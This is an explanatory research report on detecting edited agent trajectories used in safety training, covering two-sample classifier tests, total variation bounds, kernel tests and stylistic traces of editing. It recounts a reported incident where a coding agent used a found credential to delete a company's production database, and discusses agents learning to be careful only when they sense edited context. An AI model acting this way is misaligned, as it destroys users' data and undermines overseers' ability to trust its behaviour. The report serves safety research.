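# Telling edited agent trajectories from self-generated ones

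## What is an edited trajectory, and why does it matter whether it can be detected?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands. It can search files, run code and log in to services, then use the results to decide what to do next. Developers keep records of these runs, called trajectories, and use them to train models. An edited trajectory is one in which a person or a model has changed or replaced at least one of the agent's steps. For example, one way to make an agent safer is to take a run in which it did something harmful, rewrite the record so that the agent does the right thing, and train the model on the new version.

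The rewritten text may differ from anything the agent would have written at that point, and a statistical test or the agent itself may be able to detect the difference. Researchers have run few experiments that test this directly on agents trained for safety, so much of what they know comes from related work on ordinary text and conversation.

### Policies, rollouts and the training loss

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact notation for the loop in which an agent works. Before step t, the model has a prefix, cₜ, which contains the task, the tool descriptions, and everything the agent and its tools have produced so far. The model generates text, which the surrounding software interprets as an action, aₜ, such as a tool call or a closing message. The environment returns an observation, oₜ₊₁, such as the contents of a file or an error. The action and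 observation are then added to the prefix, and the loop repeats.

The policy is the rule π(aₜ | cₜ) that gives each possible action a probability, given the prefix. At a finer grain it gives a probability to every next token, the word fragments in which models read and write. A rollout is one pass from the task to the end, with the actions sampled from the policy, and the trajectory is the full record of it. The probability of a whole trajectory is then a product over its steps:

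P(trajectory | task) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | cₜ) · E(oₜ₊₁ | cₜ, aₜ)

Here E stands for the environment's response. An edit can insert words that the agent would hardly ever choose, which makes π small, or leave in an observation that the new action could not have caused, which makes E zero.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make recorded text more probable. It minimises a loss, the sum of −log π(token | everything before it) over the tokens that the developers select. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a pipeline with 30,395 demonstrations of tool use, selects only the assistant's tokens. The loss excludes tool outputs, but they stay in the context for later tokens. Training on an edited step can therefore teach the model both to produce that step and to continue from it, while an altered tool output can only teach the model to continue from that output.

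### The deleted database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it on its own, using an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, published the command, an authenticated volumeDelete request, which Railway's interface carried out as it would have for a person. Railway later recovered the data, Tom's Hardware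 reported.

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) printed the list of failings that the agent produced when the company's engineers confronted it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, and should have asked first or found a non-destructive fix. Such an account is more generated text and is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, but it makes a good specification for a corrected run.

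A simplified version of the incident, with details filled in for illustration, has five steps:

1. The agent runs the deployment script in staging. The script returns a credential error.
2. The agent searches the disk for credentials and finds an access token in an unrelated file.
3. The agent sends a request to delete a storage volume. The provider confirms the deletion.
4. The agent runs the script again. The script reports that the production database is missing.
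5. The agent tells the user what has happened.

In the corrected version the agent uses step 3 for a read-only query about which environments use the volume. The answer includes production, so the agent stops and asks the user how to proceed. (Whether step 2 was already a fault is something an editor has to decide before choosing where to cut.)

### Three kinds of edit

The smallest edit replaces only step 3. A person, another model, or the same model under a different prompt can write the new step. But on the next line, the provider still confirms a deletion that no one requested in the edited version. If the editor leaves in that confirmation and the missing database at step 4, the record contains impossible observations, and a careful reader can find the edit without considering style.

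Cutting the record off after the new step avoids this. Dai and colleagues build their training pairs this way. They run harmful requests that an attacker has spread over several turns, and keep the agent's real prefix up to the moment before its final response. They discard cases where the damage is already done, and pair each remaining prefix with a safe next action that has passed an audit. The pair includes no later observations. The same base model supplies the safe action, but it works from a view of the task that states the harmful goal openly. The pairs are used to train an add-on encoder that steers a frozen model, not to fine-tune the agent itself. The only evidence of editing left in such a pair is the new step, its wording, and the point where it joins the agent's own text. If someone fine-tunes on the database run in this form and the loss covers every assistant token, the model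 also learns step 2, where the agent hunts for other people's credentials.

An editor can also keep steps 1 and 2 and write a new ending from step 3 onward. The new steps need tool outputs that the original run never produced. Developers can get real outputs by restoring the environment to its state before step 3 and executing the new actions, which either the editor or the agent can choose. This is easy in a sandbox but hard if the run has touched outside services. Alternatively, a model can write the outputs. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) doesn't repair trajectories, but it also needs tool outputs, and it uses an "emulator LLM" to simulate the outcome of every action and pass the observation to the agent.

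Invented outputs have to agree with everything in the surviving prefix, including the volume's identifier, the names of the environments and the layout of the provider's replies. Models do not always manage this. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write more than 20,000 complete agent runs, including the observations, to train a safeguard that judges agents' behaviour, and had to filter the runs for inconsistent tool interactions and invalid sequences of actions. Any inconsistency that such a filter misses is a trace of invention that does not depend on how the agent's own messages read.

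The largest edit rewrites the run from the beginning. The editor receives the task and the failed record and produces a new one, in which the agent might report the credential error at step 1 and never look for a token. *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this, called AutoTraj. Its tasks are mathematics and search questions, but a safety team could use the same method. A generator model produced two runs for each of 10,000 questions, and a scoring rule passed 5,938 of the 20,000 runs unchanged. The other 14,062 had a wrong answer, or a right answer reached in a hesitant, long-winded or repetitive way. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was given these to repair. Its prompt asks it to analyse the faults without including the analysis in its output, and to regenerate the run "from scratch". Of the repaired runs, 7,178 passed the scoring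 rule. They make up 55% of the 13,116 records on which Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The AutoTraj prompts show how traces of wording and format arise. They forbid words such as "seems", "maybe" and "probably", and allow at most three tool calls. A run that contains a listed word scores zero for confidence, which has a weight of 0.4, so its total cannot exceed 0.6, below the pass mark of 0.86. No accepted repair therefore contains any of the listed words. The unrepaired runs had to clear the same mark, so the missing words distinguish the training set from a model's ordinary output, but not repaired runs from unrepaired ones. The rule would suit safety data poorly, because it would reject a run in which the agent writes "Maybe production uses this volume too" before a delete request, and safety data should include that kind of doubt.

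Rewriting a whole run can also introduce hindsight, because the editor has read the failed run to its end, while the agent in the new run is supposed to be starting fresh. In one worked example from Gong and colleagues, the original run searched too broadly and drew in irrelevant results, while the repaired run goes straight to the right search. The repaired text is consistent with either a better searcher working unaided or a writer who had already seen the earlier results. The database run would give a clearer example if the corrected agent remarked at step 1 that the volume also holds production data, before any tool had returned that fact. The record would then show knowledge that the agent did not yet have. Smaller edits can introduce hindsight too, but a rewritten run has more places where it can appear.

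### Why the same safe act can read differently

Text is on-policy for a model if that model sampled it in that context, and off-policy otherwise. Even unedited text can be off-policy. AutoTraj used a separately trained tool-using model as the generator because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often ignored the tool protocol, so even the 5,938 unedited runs were off-policy for the model being trained.

Whether a trajectory is typical of a model also depends on the context. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026), the agent repairs its own failures. The model receives the task, its failed run and feedback from an automatic checker, then proposes corrected runs. For executable tasks, the researchers reset the environment and execute each proposal before accepting it as training data. The model writes the repairs itself, but it has seen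 the failure, which an agent attempting the task for the first time has not. A repair can therefore be typical of the model given the repair prompt but rare given the task alone. Selection adds a further shift, because the accepted repairs are an unusual subset of what the model proposed.

Suppose the agent and an outside editor would both always run the read-only query after step 2. The agent introduces it with a curt "Checking the volume first" nine times in ten, and otherwise with a full sentence on the dangers of destructive operations. The editor uses the full sentence nine times in ten and the curt one otherwise. A reader who guesses the author from the introduction alone is right 90% of the time, even though the action is the same. A trajectory contains dozens of such choices, such as which command to run, how long to deliberate, and whether to format a reply as a list, and a reader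 can combine the evidence from all of them.

Fine-tuning does not separate the act from the phrasing either. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss (using natural logarithms), while a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. A few unfamiliar phrases can therefore add more to the loss than the handful of tokens that make the tool call safe.

Sometimes the action itself is unusual for the agent. If the agent would delete the volume in 95 of 100 continuations of this prefix, the read-only query is improbable however naturally the editor phrases it. Some of the gap between edited and self-generated text is therefore the correction itself, and removing the whole gap would also remove what the edit is meant to teach. To find out what a detector responds to, researchers can use a control edit, which rewrites the wording of a trajectory but leaves its actions unchanged.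 A detector that flags control edits as often as safety edits is responding to the rewriting.

### Detectors, and the two worries

Three methods can detect an edit. The first is to train a separate classifier on labelled examples of edited and unedited records; if it beats chance on new records, the two sets differ. The second is to examine the probabilities that the agent's own model assigns to each recorded token and the internal states it forms while reading them. An editor's phrase at step 3, for example, might appear as a run of low-probability tokens. The third is to ask the model whether it wrote step 3. Their results can differ. A classifier could succeed by detecting a stray double space that has no influence on the agent's decisions, and a model's internal states could separate the two kinds of text even when its answers are no better than chance.

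Detectability matters partly because a detectable edit may signal a mismatch between the training data and the agent's behaviour. Part of the training then teaches the agent to imitate someone else's style. Worse, the data may show safe decisions in situations that the agent seldom reaches by itself. For example, a rewritten run that reports the credential error at step 1 doesn't teach the agent what to do when it already has the token.

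The other worry is that the agent may learn to be careful only when it sees signs of editing. If every careful decision in the training data follows smooth, doubt-free prose, a model that is careful only after such prose can have the same loss as one that is always careful. In deployment, the prefix is the agent's own rougher text, so the first model may not be careful there. The possible cues depend on where the edit begins. If a single step is replaced, the agent wrote everything before it, and only the editor's lead-in to the tool call could serve as a cue. If the whole trajectory is rewritten, every earlier step could also serve as one.

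## How does a classifier test whether two sets of trajectories differ?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 edited runs and 1,000 that the agent produced unaided. Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart can find differences that comparing chosen averages, such as the number of words per step, would miss. If both sets came from the same distribution, nothing in a run would help identify its set, and any classifier would be right about half the time on runs it had not seen in training. Accuracy reliably above half means the sets come from different distributions.

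### The test in five steps

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give the procedure for two samples of equal size:

1. Label every record in one sample 0 and every record in the other 1, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Run the classifier on the test set and count the share of labels it gets right.
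5. Work out how often chance alone would give a share at least that high. If this probability, the p-value, is below a limit fixed in advance (usually 0.05), reject the hypothesis that both samples came from one distribution.

The test set has to be separate because a flexible classifier can memorise its training records. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) points out that the classifier's accuracy on those records may then be close to 100% whether the labels are true or randomly shuffled.

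Step 5 needs a null distribution, which is the spread of results to expect when the two samples do not differ. In that case every guess amounts to a coin toss, so the number of correct labels among n test records follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. For large n the accuracy is approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 400 test records, the standard deviation is √(1/1600), or 0.025. A classifier that labels 224 of them correctly has an accuracy of 56%, which gives

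z = (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.025 = 2.4

Chance would produce a result this high less than 1% of the time, so the developer can reject "same distribution".

The coin-toss reasoning assumes that the two classes are the same size. In the AutoTraj training set, 55% of the runs are repaired, so a classifier that labeled every run as repaired would be right 55% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, would be 50%.

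### From accuracy to total variation

The p-value does not give the size of the difference. Total variation does. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of a record x under each distribution, then

TV = ½ ∑ₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

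Total variation determines how well the best possible classifier can do. With equal classes, that classifier assigns each record to whichever distribution makes it more probable, so its accuracy is ½ ∑ₓ max(P(x), Q(x)). The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The averages add up to 1 over all records, and the half-gaps add up to TV. Therefore

best possible accuracy = ½ (1 + TV) = 1/2 + TV/2

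*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same identity in terms of error and uses it to rank synthetic images by how closely they resemble real ones. In the earlier example of the curt and full introductions to a database query, the total variation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the identity gives the reader's 90% accuracy.

A trained classifier can fall short of the best possible accuracy but cannot beat it. Its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of new records, therefore gives only a lower bound:

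TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

A true accuracy of 56% would put total variation at 0.12 or more, but the measured 56% is subject to sampling error. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) subtracts a margin for this error. If the 400 test records are half edited and half unedited, and the classifier gets 56% of each kind right, the paper's formula gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.04. The data therefore don't rule out a small difference, even though they reject "same distribution" at p < 0.01.

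Michel and Näf designed the bound to be reported alongside the p-value. Two real samples rarely come from exactly the same distribution, so with enough data a flexible classifier will reject the hypothesis that they do, however small the difference. This is almost certain to happen with a large collection of edited trajectories. The bound is then the useful result, although a large total variation does not necessarily mean the difference matters for training.

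### Statistical power and failed tests

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximation for a classifier whose true accuracy is 1/2 + ε. With a p-value limit of 0.05,

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and n is again the number of test records. For a true accuracy of 56%, the power is about 33% with 100 test records, 78% with 400 and 98% with 1,000. A developer with 100 test records would therefore miss this difference two times in three. Moving records from the training set to the test set raises n, but it can lower ε, because the classifier then has less to learn from.

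A classifier may also fail to tell the two sets apart because it is too weak. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) built two distributions for which they calculated that the best possible accuracy was 65%. A neural network trained on too few samples scored about 50%, and so did one with too few hidden units. Both results would suggest that the distributions were identical, although the total variation distance between them was 0.3. Bischoff and colleagues warn that anyone who wants a low score can get one by putting too little work into the classifier. A developer who hopes to show that edited runs look natural has an incentive to do this.

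Differences that affect only a few records are also easy to miss. Michel and Näf simulated two samples of 10,000 points, in which about 1% of the second sample came from a different source. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The usual cutoff assigns a point to the second sample when its estimated probability of belonging there exceeds 0.5, and at that cutoff the test did not detect the difference (p = 0.65). With the cutoff at 0.7, the forest assigned only 88 points to the second sample, 75 of them correctly, and the p-value fell to 0.0009. An editor who leaves a distinctive phrase in one run out of a hundred would create the same pattern. Trying cutoffs on the test set until one works produces false positives, so the developer has to choose the cutoff on the training set or use a method that accounts for the search, such as Michel and Näf's adaptive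 bound.

A developer can check what a test is able to detect by planting a difference of known size. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) does something similar with ordinary text, to evaluate tests for whether a provider has quietly replaced a language model with a cheaper version. It mixes completions from a compressed model into those from the original, in proportions from 0 to 100%, and measures the tests' power at each proportion. For trajectories, a developer could build a sample in which a fifth of the runs are edited and compare it with unedited runs. This cuts the total variation to a fifth of its full value, so if the best possible accuracy between the pure sets is 90%, it falls to 58% with the mixture. If the test cannot detect the mixture, its failure to find a difference in another dataset does not rule out one of that size.

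### Accuracy, scores and kernels

Most classifiers produce a score for each record, but accuracy uses only which side of a cutoff the score falls on. A record with a 51% estimated chance of being edited counts the same as one with a 99% chance. Accuracy is also coarse on small test sets. With 40 records, it can change only in steps of 2.5 percentage points. Rosenblatt and colleagues found in simulations that this coarseness reduces statistical power.

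One alternative is to compare the average scores of the two samples. Another is to use AUROC, which is the probability that a random edited record scores above a random unedited one and requires no cutoff. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies AUROC to synthetic system logs to catch artefacts in logs that satisfy every rule about which event may follow which, and edited trajectories need the same kind of check.

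A score test can get its p-value from a permutation test. The developer calculates the difference in average scores between the two sets, then recalculates it after each of several hundred random shuffles of the test records' labels. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original one.

Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) explain in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* why scores should do better. When the two samples are the same size and a classifier gives a record the correct probability p of belonging to the first, p/(1 − p) is the record's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. No test has more power at a given false-positive rate than one based on this likelihood ratio. The argument requires the classifier's probabilities to approach the true ones everywhere, which Cai and colleagues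 concede is a strong condition.

Kernel tests start from a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two records are. The usual statistic, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares similarity within the samples to similarity between them:

MMD² = average k within the first sample + average k within the second − 2 × average k between them

If the distributions match, this is zero apart from sampling error. For some kernels, including the common Gaussian kernel, the true value is zero only if they match. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) show in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that the accuracy test and the average-score test are MMD tests with particular kernels. They also train a neural network to produce a kernel that gives the test as much power as possible. The table gives the share of real differences that each method detected in their experiments, at a p-value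 limit of 0.05.

| Data | Accuracy | Average score | Gaussian kernel | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics, 3,000 samples | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Particle physics, 5,000 samples | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Real and generated digits, 200 images each | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Real and generated digits, 400 images each | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Two photograph collections, 1,031 test images each | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

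Tests based on classifier scores usually did better than tests based on accuracy, but not on 5,000 particle-physics samples. The Gaussian kernel did well on the physics data, which have only four dimensions, and badly on images, where raw distance is a poor measure of similarity. The deep kernel did at least as well as the others in every row. Part of its advantage is that training fixes only how it represents records, so the test data can determine the direction of the difference, whereas a classifier test uses a scoring function already fixed in training. None of these experiments used text, so it is only a reasonable guess that the ranking holds for trajectories.

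A simple kernel has more power when the developer knows which feature of the trajectories is likely to differ. *AgentProv* (2026), which also tests for substituted models, applies MMD to agents' choices of tool. Its kernel is 1 if two samples come from the same prompt template and show the same choice, and 0 otherwise. With enough samples, this detects any difference in how often agents choose each tool, but it ignores wording. The kernel in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. That suits completions of up to 50 tokens, but in a long trajectory, one extra word near the start would shift every later token out of position.

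Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2020), in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing*, compare an accuracy test with the classical test for a difference in means, using two bell-shaped distributions that differ only in their means. The accuracy test is 1/√π, or about 56%, as efficient, so it needs roughly 1.8 times as much data for the same power. They recommend a purpose-built test when data are scarce and the likely difference is easy to specify, and a flexible classifier when the data are complex and the likely difference is hard to specify. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) is more favourable to accuracy tests, proving that the sample size they need to detect a given total variation distance is close to the smallest that any test could achieve.

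Edited trajectories fit Kim and colleagues' description of complex data, because traces of editing can appear anywhere from a lead-in phrase to the order of the tool calls. With a few hundred records, the classifier's scores are a good choice for computing the p-value. Balanced accuracy is worth reporting beside it because it is easier to interpret and converts directly into a bound on total variation.

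### Which trajectories to compare

Comparing edited runs with their unsafe originals is nearly useless for detecting traces of editing. In the database example, a classifier can separate the two sets perfectly by checking for the delete request, even if the editor has imitated the agent's style flawlessly. The total variation between the sets is therefore 1, and the correction alone can account for all of it.

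The agent's own safe runs make a better reference, and control edits help explain any difference. The same person or model has to make both the control edits and the safety edits, and has to rewrite the same parts of the run in each case.

| Comparison | What the classifier could detect |
|---|---|
| Edited runs and unsafe originals | The safe act, and any trace of editing |
| Control edits of unsafe originals and the originals | The editor's wording |
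| Edited runs and the agent's own safe runs | Any departure from how the agent acts and writes when it is safe |
| Edited runs and control edits of the agent's safe runs | Traces specific to the correction, such as hindsight |
| Two random halves of the agent's safe runs | Nothing, unless the test is faulty |

Suppose a strong classifier tells edited runs from the agent's safe runs with 85% accuracy, but with only 52% accuracy after the same editor rewords the safe runs. The classifier was then mostly detecting the editor's general style. If accuracy instead stays near 85% after the rewording, the edited runs differ in some other way. The editor may have used knowledge from later in the failed run, or chosen safe actions that the agent rarely takes.

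Collecting the agent's own safe runs for comparison is difficult. Runs in which the agent was careful from the start tend to come from easier tasks, or never reach the point where it holds someone else's token. For a fairer reference set, the developer starts from the same prefixes as the edited runs, restoring the environment to its state just before step 3, sampling many continuations from the agent, and keeping the safe ones. If the agent deletes the volume in 95 of 100 continuations, collecting 200 safe ones takes about 4,000 samples. At some prefixes the agent may never act safely, and then no natural reference exists. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt would produce safe runs, but they would show how the agent writes after a reminder rather than how it normally writes.

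Even from the same prefix, the agent may prefer a different safe act from the editor's. If the agent usually stops to ask the user a question and the editor usually inserts a query, a classifier will detect that difference. Comparing queries only with queries and questions only with questions removes it, much as *AgentProv* compares tool choices only within a prompt template.

The developer can also give the classifier only part of each record. Michel and Näf use the fact that reducing data to a summary can never increase total variation, so any difference in a part is also a difference in the whole. If a classifier is at chance on the sequence of tool calls alone but well above chance on the step 3 prose alone, the detectable difference is probably in the wording. For single-step edits compared with their own originals, a classifier given only steps 1 and 2 has to be at chance, because the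 editor did not change those steps. Any other result points to a mistake in preparing the data.

### Keeping originals and edits together

An original and its edit share a task, a prefix and details such as the volume's identifier. If the developer shuffles individual records before splitting them, one member of a pair often lands in the training set and the other in the test set. This does more damage than the usual leak of test data, and it lowers measured accuracy instead of raising it. For example, a classifier that only memorises identifiers would match an edited test record to the original in its training set and wrongly label it as an original. With 80% of the records in training, it would mislabel the roughly 80% of test records whose partner it had seen and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of about 10%. A better classifier would make this error less often, but the error could still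 hide a real difference between the two sets.

Memorising can instead raise accuracy when an editor has produced several versions of each original. An edited run in the test set then tends to have other edits of the same original in the training set, with the same label, so the classifier can label it correctly from their shared identifier. This can happen even if the editing left no trace that would help with a new run. Splitting by original run prevents both problems, because an original and all its edits stay on the same side of the split. If several runs share a task, splitting by task is safer.

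Pairs also change the null distribution. The variance 1/(4n) assumes that the classifier's successes on different records are independent, but successes within a pair are not. Suppose the 400 test records are 200 pairs, and accuracy is again 56%. When the classifier gives both members of a pair the same label, it always gets exactly one right, so the pair provides no evidence. Only pairs given two different labels count, and the classifier gets both members of those right or both wrong. If there are 60 such pairs, 224 correct labels mean 42 pairs right and 18 wrong, and z rises to 3.1. If all 200 pairs receive different labels, 112 are right and 88 wrong, and z falls to 1.7. The standard calculation can therefore make the evidence look much weaker or much stronger than it is.

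A permutation test can account for the pairing by shuffling labels only within pairs. Shuffling them across all records would create pairs with two edits or two originals, which never occur in the real data. The developer can toss a coin for each pair and swap its two labels on heads. When comparing edited runs with fresh continuations from the same prefix, the developer can likewise shuffle labels only among records that share a prefix.

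*AgentHabit* (2026), which compares how different models behave on everyday tasks, builds the pairing into the classifier. It subtracts one trajectory's features from the other's and trains the classifier to tell from the difference which model produced which. The classifier is trained on 16 tasks and tested on a held-out seventeenth. Results are averaged within each task, so a task with many related pairs still counts once. Subtracting the features of an edited trajectory from those of its original would cancel everything they share and leave only the edit.

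The paired question is easier, though. If an editor adds 20 words to every run, and runs vary in length by thousands of words, the edited run is always the longer one in its pair, but length is almost useless for classifying a single run. Paired accuracy can therefore be 100% even when the total variation is close to zero, so the identity for single records does not apply to it. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025), which compares sets of ordinary text, tests whether the average difference within pairs is zero for paired data, and whether the two distributions match for unpaired data. An agent in deployment does not see the original beside the edit, so the unpaired result is closer to what it could use as a cue.

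### Length, task mix and formatting

A classifier uses any difference that helps it tell the two sets apart, including differences unrelated to how the editor writes. For trajectories, the most obvious one is length. Dai and colleagues' training pairs stop at the new safe step, whereas a complete run goes on to the agent's final message, so a classifier would separate them almost perfectly from the number of steps alone. Cutting both sets at the same step removes that cue, although a long new step may still stand out among short ones.

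The mix of tasks can have the same effect. If 60% of the edited runs involve databases but only 40% of the agent's safe runs do, a classifier that only detects the topic will be right 60% of the time. On 400 test records that gives z = 4, a decisive result even though the classifier has detected no trace of editing. Matching the sets task by task removes the difference, and sampling both from the same prefixes does so automatically.

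Formatting cues are smaller and more numerous. An editing program may write its tool calls with different spacing, drop the timestamps, or leave one of its own tags in the text. Timing can also be a cue. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) trains classifiers to identify the model behind a web-browsing agent, using the time between actions, the frequency of clicks and the mix of action types. It treats each identification as specific to the software the model uses to control the browser. If one set of trajectories comes from live runs and the other from replays, a classifier could detect the replay software instead of the editor. Running both sets through the same software and saving them with the same code prevents many of these differences.

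In *TRACER* (2026), a language model judges which of two conversations a model wrote. The prompt tells the judge to ignore length, topic and the number of turns, and neutral labels such as "tool_a" replace the tool names on both sides. The labels remove one cue, but the judge may not manage to ignore the others. A trained classifier takes no instructions, so the cues have to be removed from the data, and filters remove only those that someone has anticipated. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) filters for some cues when it uses Claude Sonnet 5 to write synthetic reasoning traces. It accepts a trace only if it follows the required format, falls within set length limits, and contains nothing from the instructions given to the writer.

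A second classifier can show how much the known cues contribute. The developer trains it only on length, number of steps, task type and formatting counts, and compares its accuracy with that of the full classifier. If both reach 70%, there is no evidence that the wording or the actions add anything. If the full classifier is much more accurate, Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the features it relies on and the records it labels most confidently. Those records may share a phrase typical of the editor, or a stray character from the export script. If the cause is a stray character, the developer has to fix the script and repeat the test on fresh records, because the old test set has already influenced the design.

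## What measurable traces separate edited text from a model's own output?

Chat models write so differently that a classifier can usually identify which one wrote a single reply. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 replies from each. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, on 10,000 replies per chat model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chat model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the choice was only between GPT-4o and Claude, it was right 99.3% of the time, so the total variation distance between their reply distributions is close to 1.

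A classifier could probably easily detect a run that an outside model had rewritten entirely. Editors from the agent's own model family are harder to tell apart from the agent. In AutoTraj, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct repaired the runs on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct later trained. Sun and colleagues tested this pair on chat replies, and their classifier separated them with 81.2% accuracy, which implies a total variation distance of about 0.6 or more. If the agent repairs its own runs, the traces may be fainter still. When one Llama model wrote both sets of replies under different sampling settings, the best accuracy for any two settings was 59.6%. But a repair prompt changes a model's output far more than a sampling setting does, so self-repaired runs could be easier to detect than this figure suggests.

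To locate the traces, Sun and colleagues altered the five chat models' replies in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Text given to the classifier | Five-way accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with all words masked | 73.1% |
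| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese by GPT-4o mini | 91.8% |
| Summarised by GPT-4o mini | 58.1% |

Most of the evidence is in word choice. Even a logistic regression on single words and word pairs identified the source model with 85.5% accuracy. "Certainly" and "overall" were signs of GPT-4o, while "according to" and "based on" were signs of Claude. In a trajectory, the sentence that introduces a tool call could provide the same kind of evidence.

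The last three rows show that an author's traces remain after another model rewrites the text. GPT-4o mini rewrote every reply in those tests, so they don't measure how well a classifier can tell a rewritten reply from an untouched one.

Models also pick up traces of authorship from the text they train on. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on replies from Llama and another on replies from Gemma, and a classifier then told the two copies' own replies apart with 98.9% accuracy. An agent trained on edited runs is therefore likely to pick up some of the editor's style, so a developer should measure the gap between agent and editor before training.

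### Detectors of AI editing

Several detectors do compare edited text with unedited text, but their developers built them for human originals. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, trained a model to estimate how much an AI has changed a person's text, given only the edited version. They took human writing from before the release of large chat models and had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit it, drawing on a list of 303 instructions. For each pair they calculated a distance between original and edit. One version of the distance compares the embeddings of the two texts. Another counts how many phrases in the edit have a close match in the original. A 24-billion-parameter model then learned to predict the distance from the edit alone. With two cutoffs on its score, it sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, against 74.7% for the best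 rival detector. (Three of the four authors work at Pangram Labs, which makes AI-text detectors.)

An agent's trajectory is AI text before anyone edits it, so a score that measures AI involvement has no room to rise when another model edits it. Thai and colleagues report that, in a test with 412 documents, one pass of AI editing raised the score of human texts by 0.38 on average but changed the score of AI texts by only −0.05. The score can help a teacher check essays, but it is almost useless to a developer whose agent and editor are both models. Human edits are easier to detect. When experts revised model outputs, the score fell in 88.9% of documents, by 0.33 on average.

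*MixDetect* (2026) gives every word its own editing score, so it could in principle show which step of a run an editor replaced. Its scores for whole texts rank documents in nearly the same order as EditLens's (rank correlation above 0.9), so it probably has the same difficulty with AI originals.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* that editing by a model leaves different traces from full generation, not just weaker ones. They had three models edit 1,000 human documents under 31 instructions and measured 14 features of style in the results. Text that a model writes from scratch has a more varied vocabulary than human text and spreads its words more evenly. Editing barely changed the variety of the vocabulary and made the spread slightly less even. Its main effect was to lower the share of content words, such as nouns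 and verbs, by 3.1 standard deviations.

That large figure comes from comparing each edit with its original, which a reader who has only the edit cannot do. Logistic regression on single texts, using all 14 features, separated edited from human text with an AUROC of 0.80 and edited from fully generated text with an AUROC of 0.98. A smaller version of EditLens did better on the first comparison (0.97) than on the second (0.85). Shan and colleagues did not study edits of AI text, so none of these values carries over to trajectories. But if single replaced steps and whole rewritten runs also leave different traces, a classifier trained on one kind of edit may miss the other.

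### Habits in tool use

None of these studies classifies agent trajectories of any kind, including edited safety trajectories. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does study agents, but it uses unedited runs and measures how similar two agents are rather than training a classifier. To find which agents might have learned from another model's outputs, the researchers ran 18 models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, 50 tasks for each.

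Two agents that cancel a flight both have to call the cancellation tool, so that call isn't evidence of a shared habit. Yang and colleagues therefore count a tool as mandatory for a task if every model that completed the task used it, and as optional if only some did. They measure how often two models make the same choice about optional tools. In one exchange of goods, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 both began by looking up the customer's email address, while GPT-5 went straight to the name and postcode. Including mandatory tools would have raised the agreement between Claude and models from other developers by 12.2 percentage points on average.

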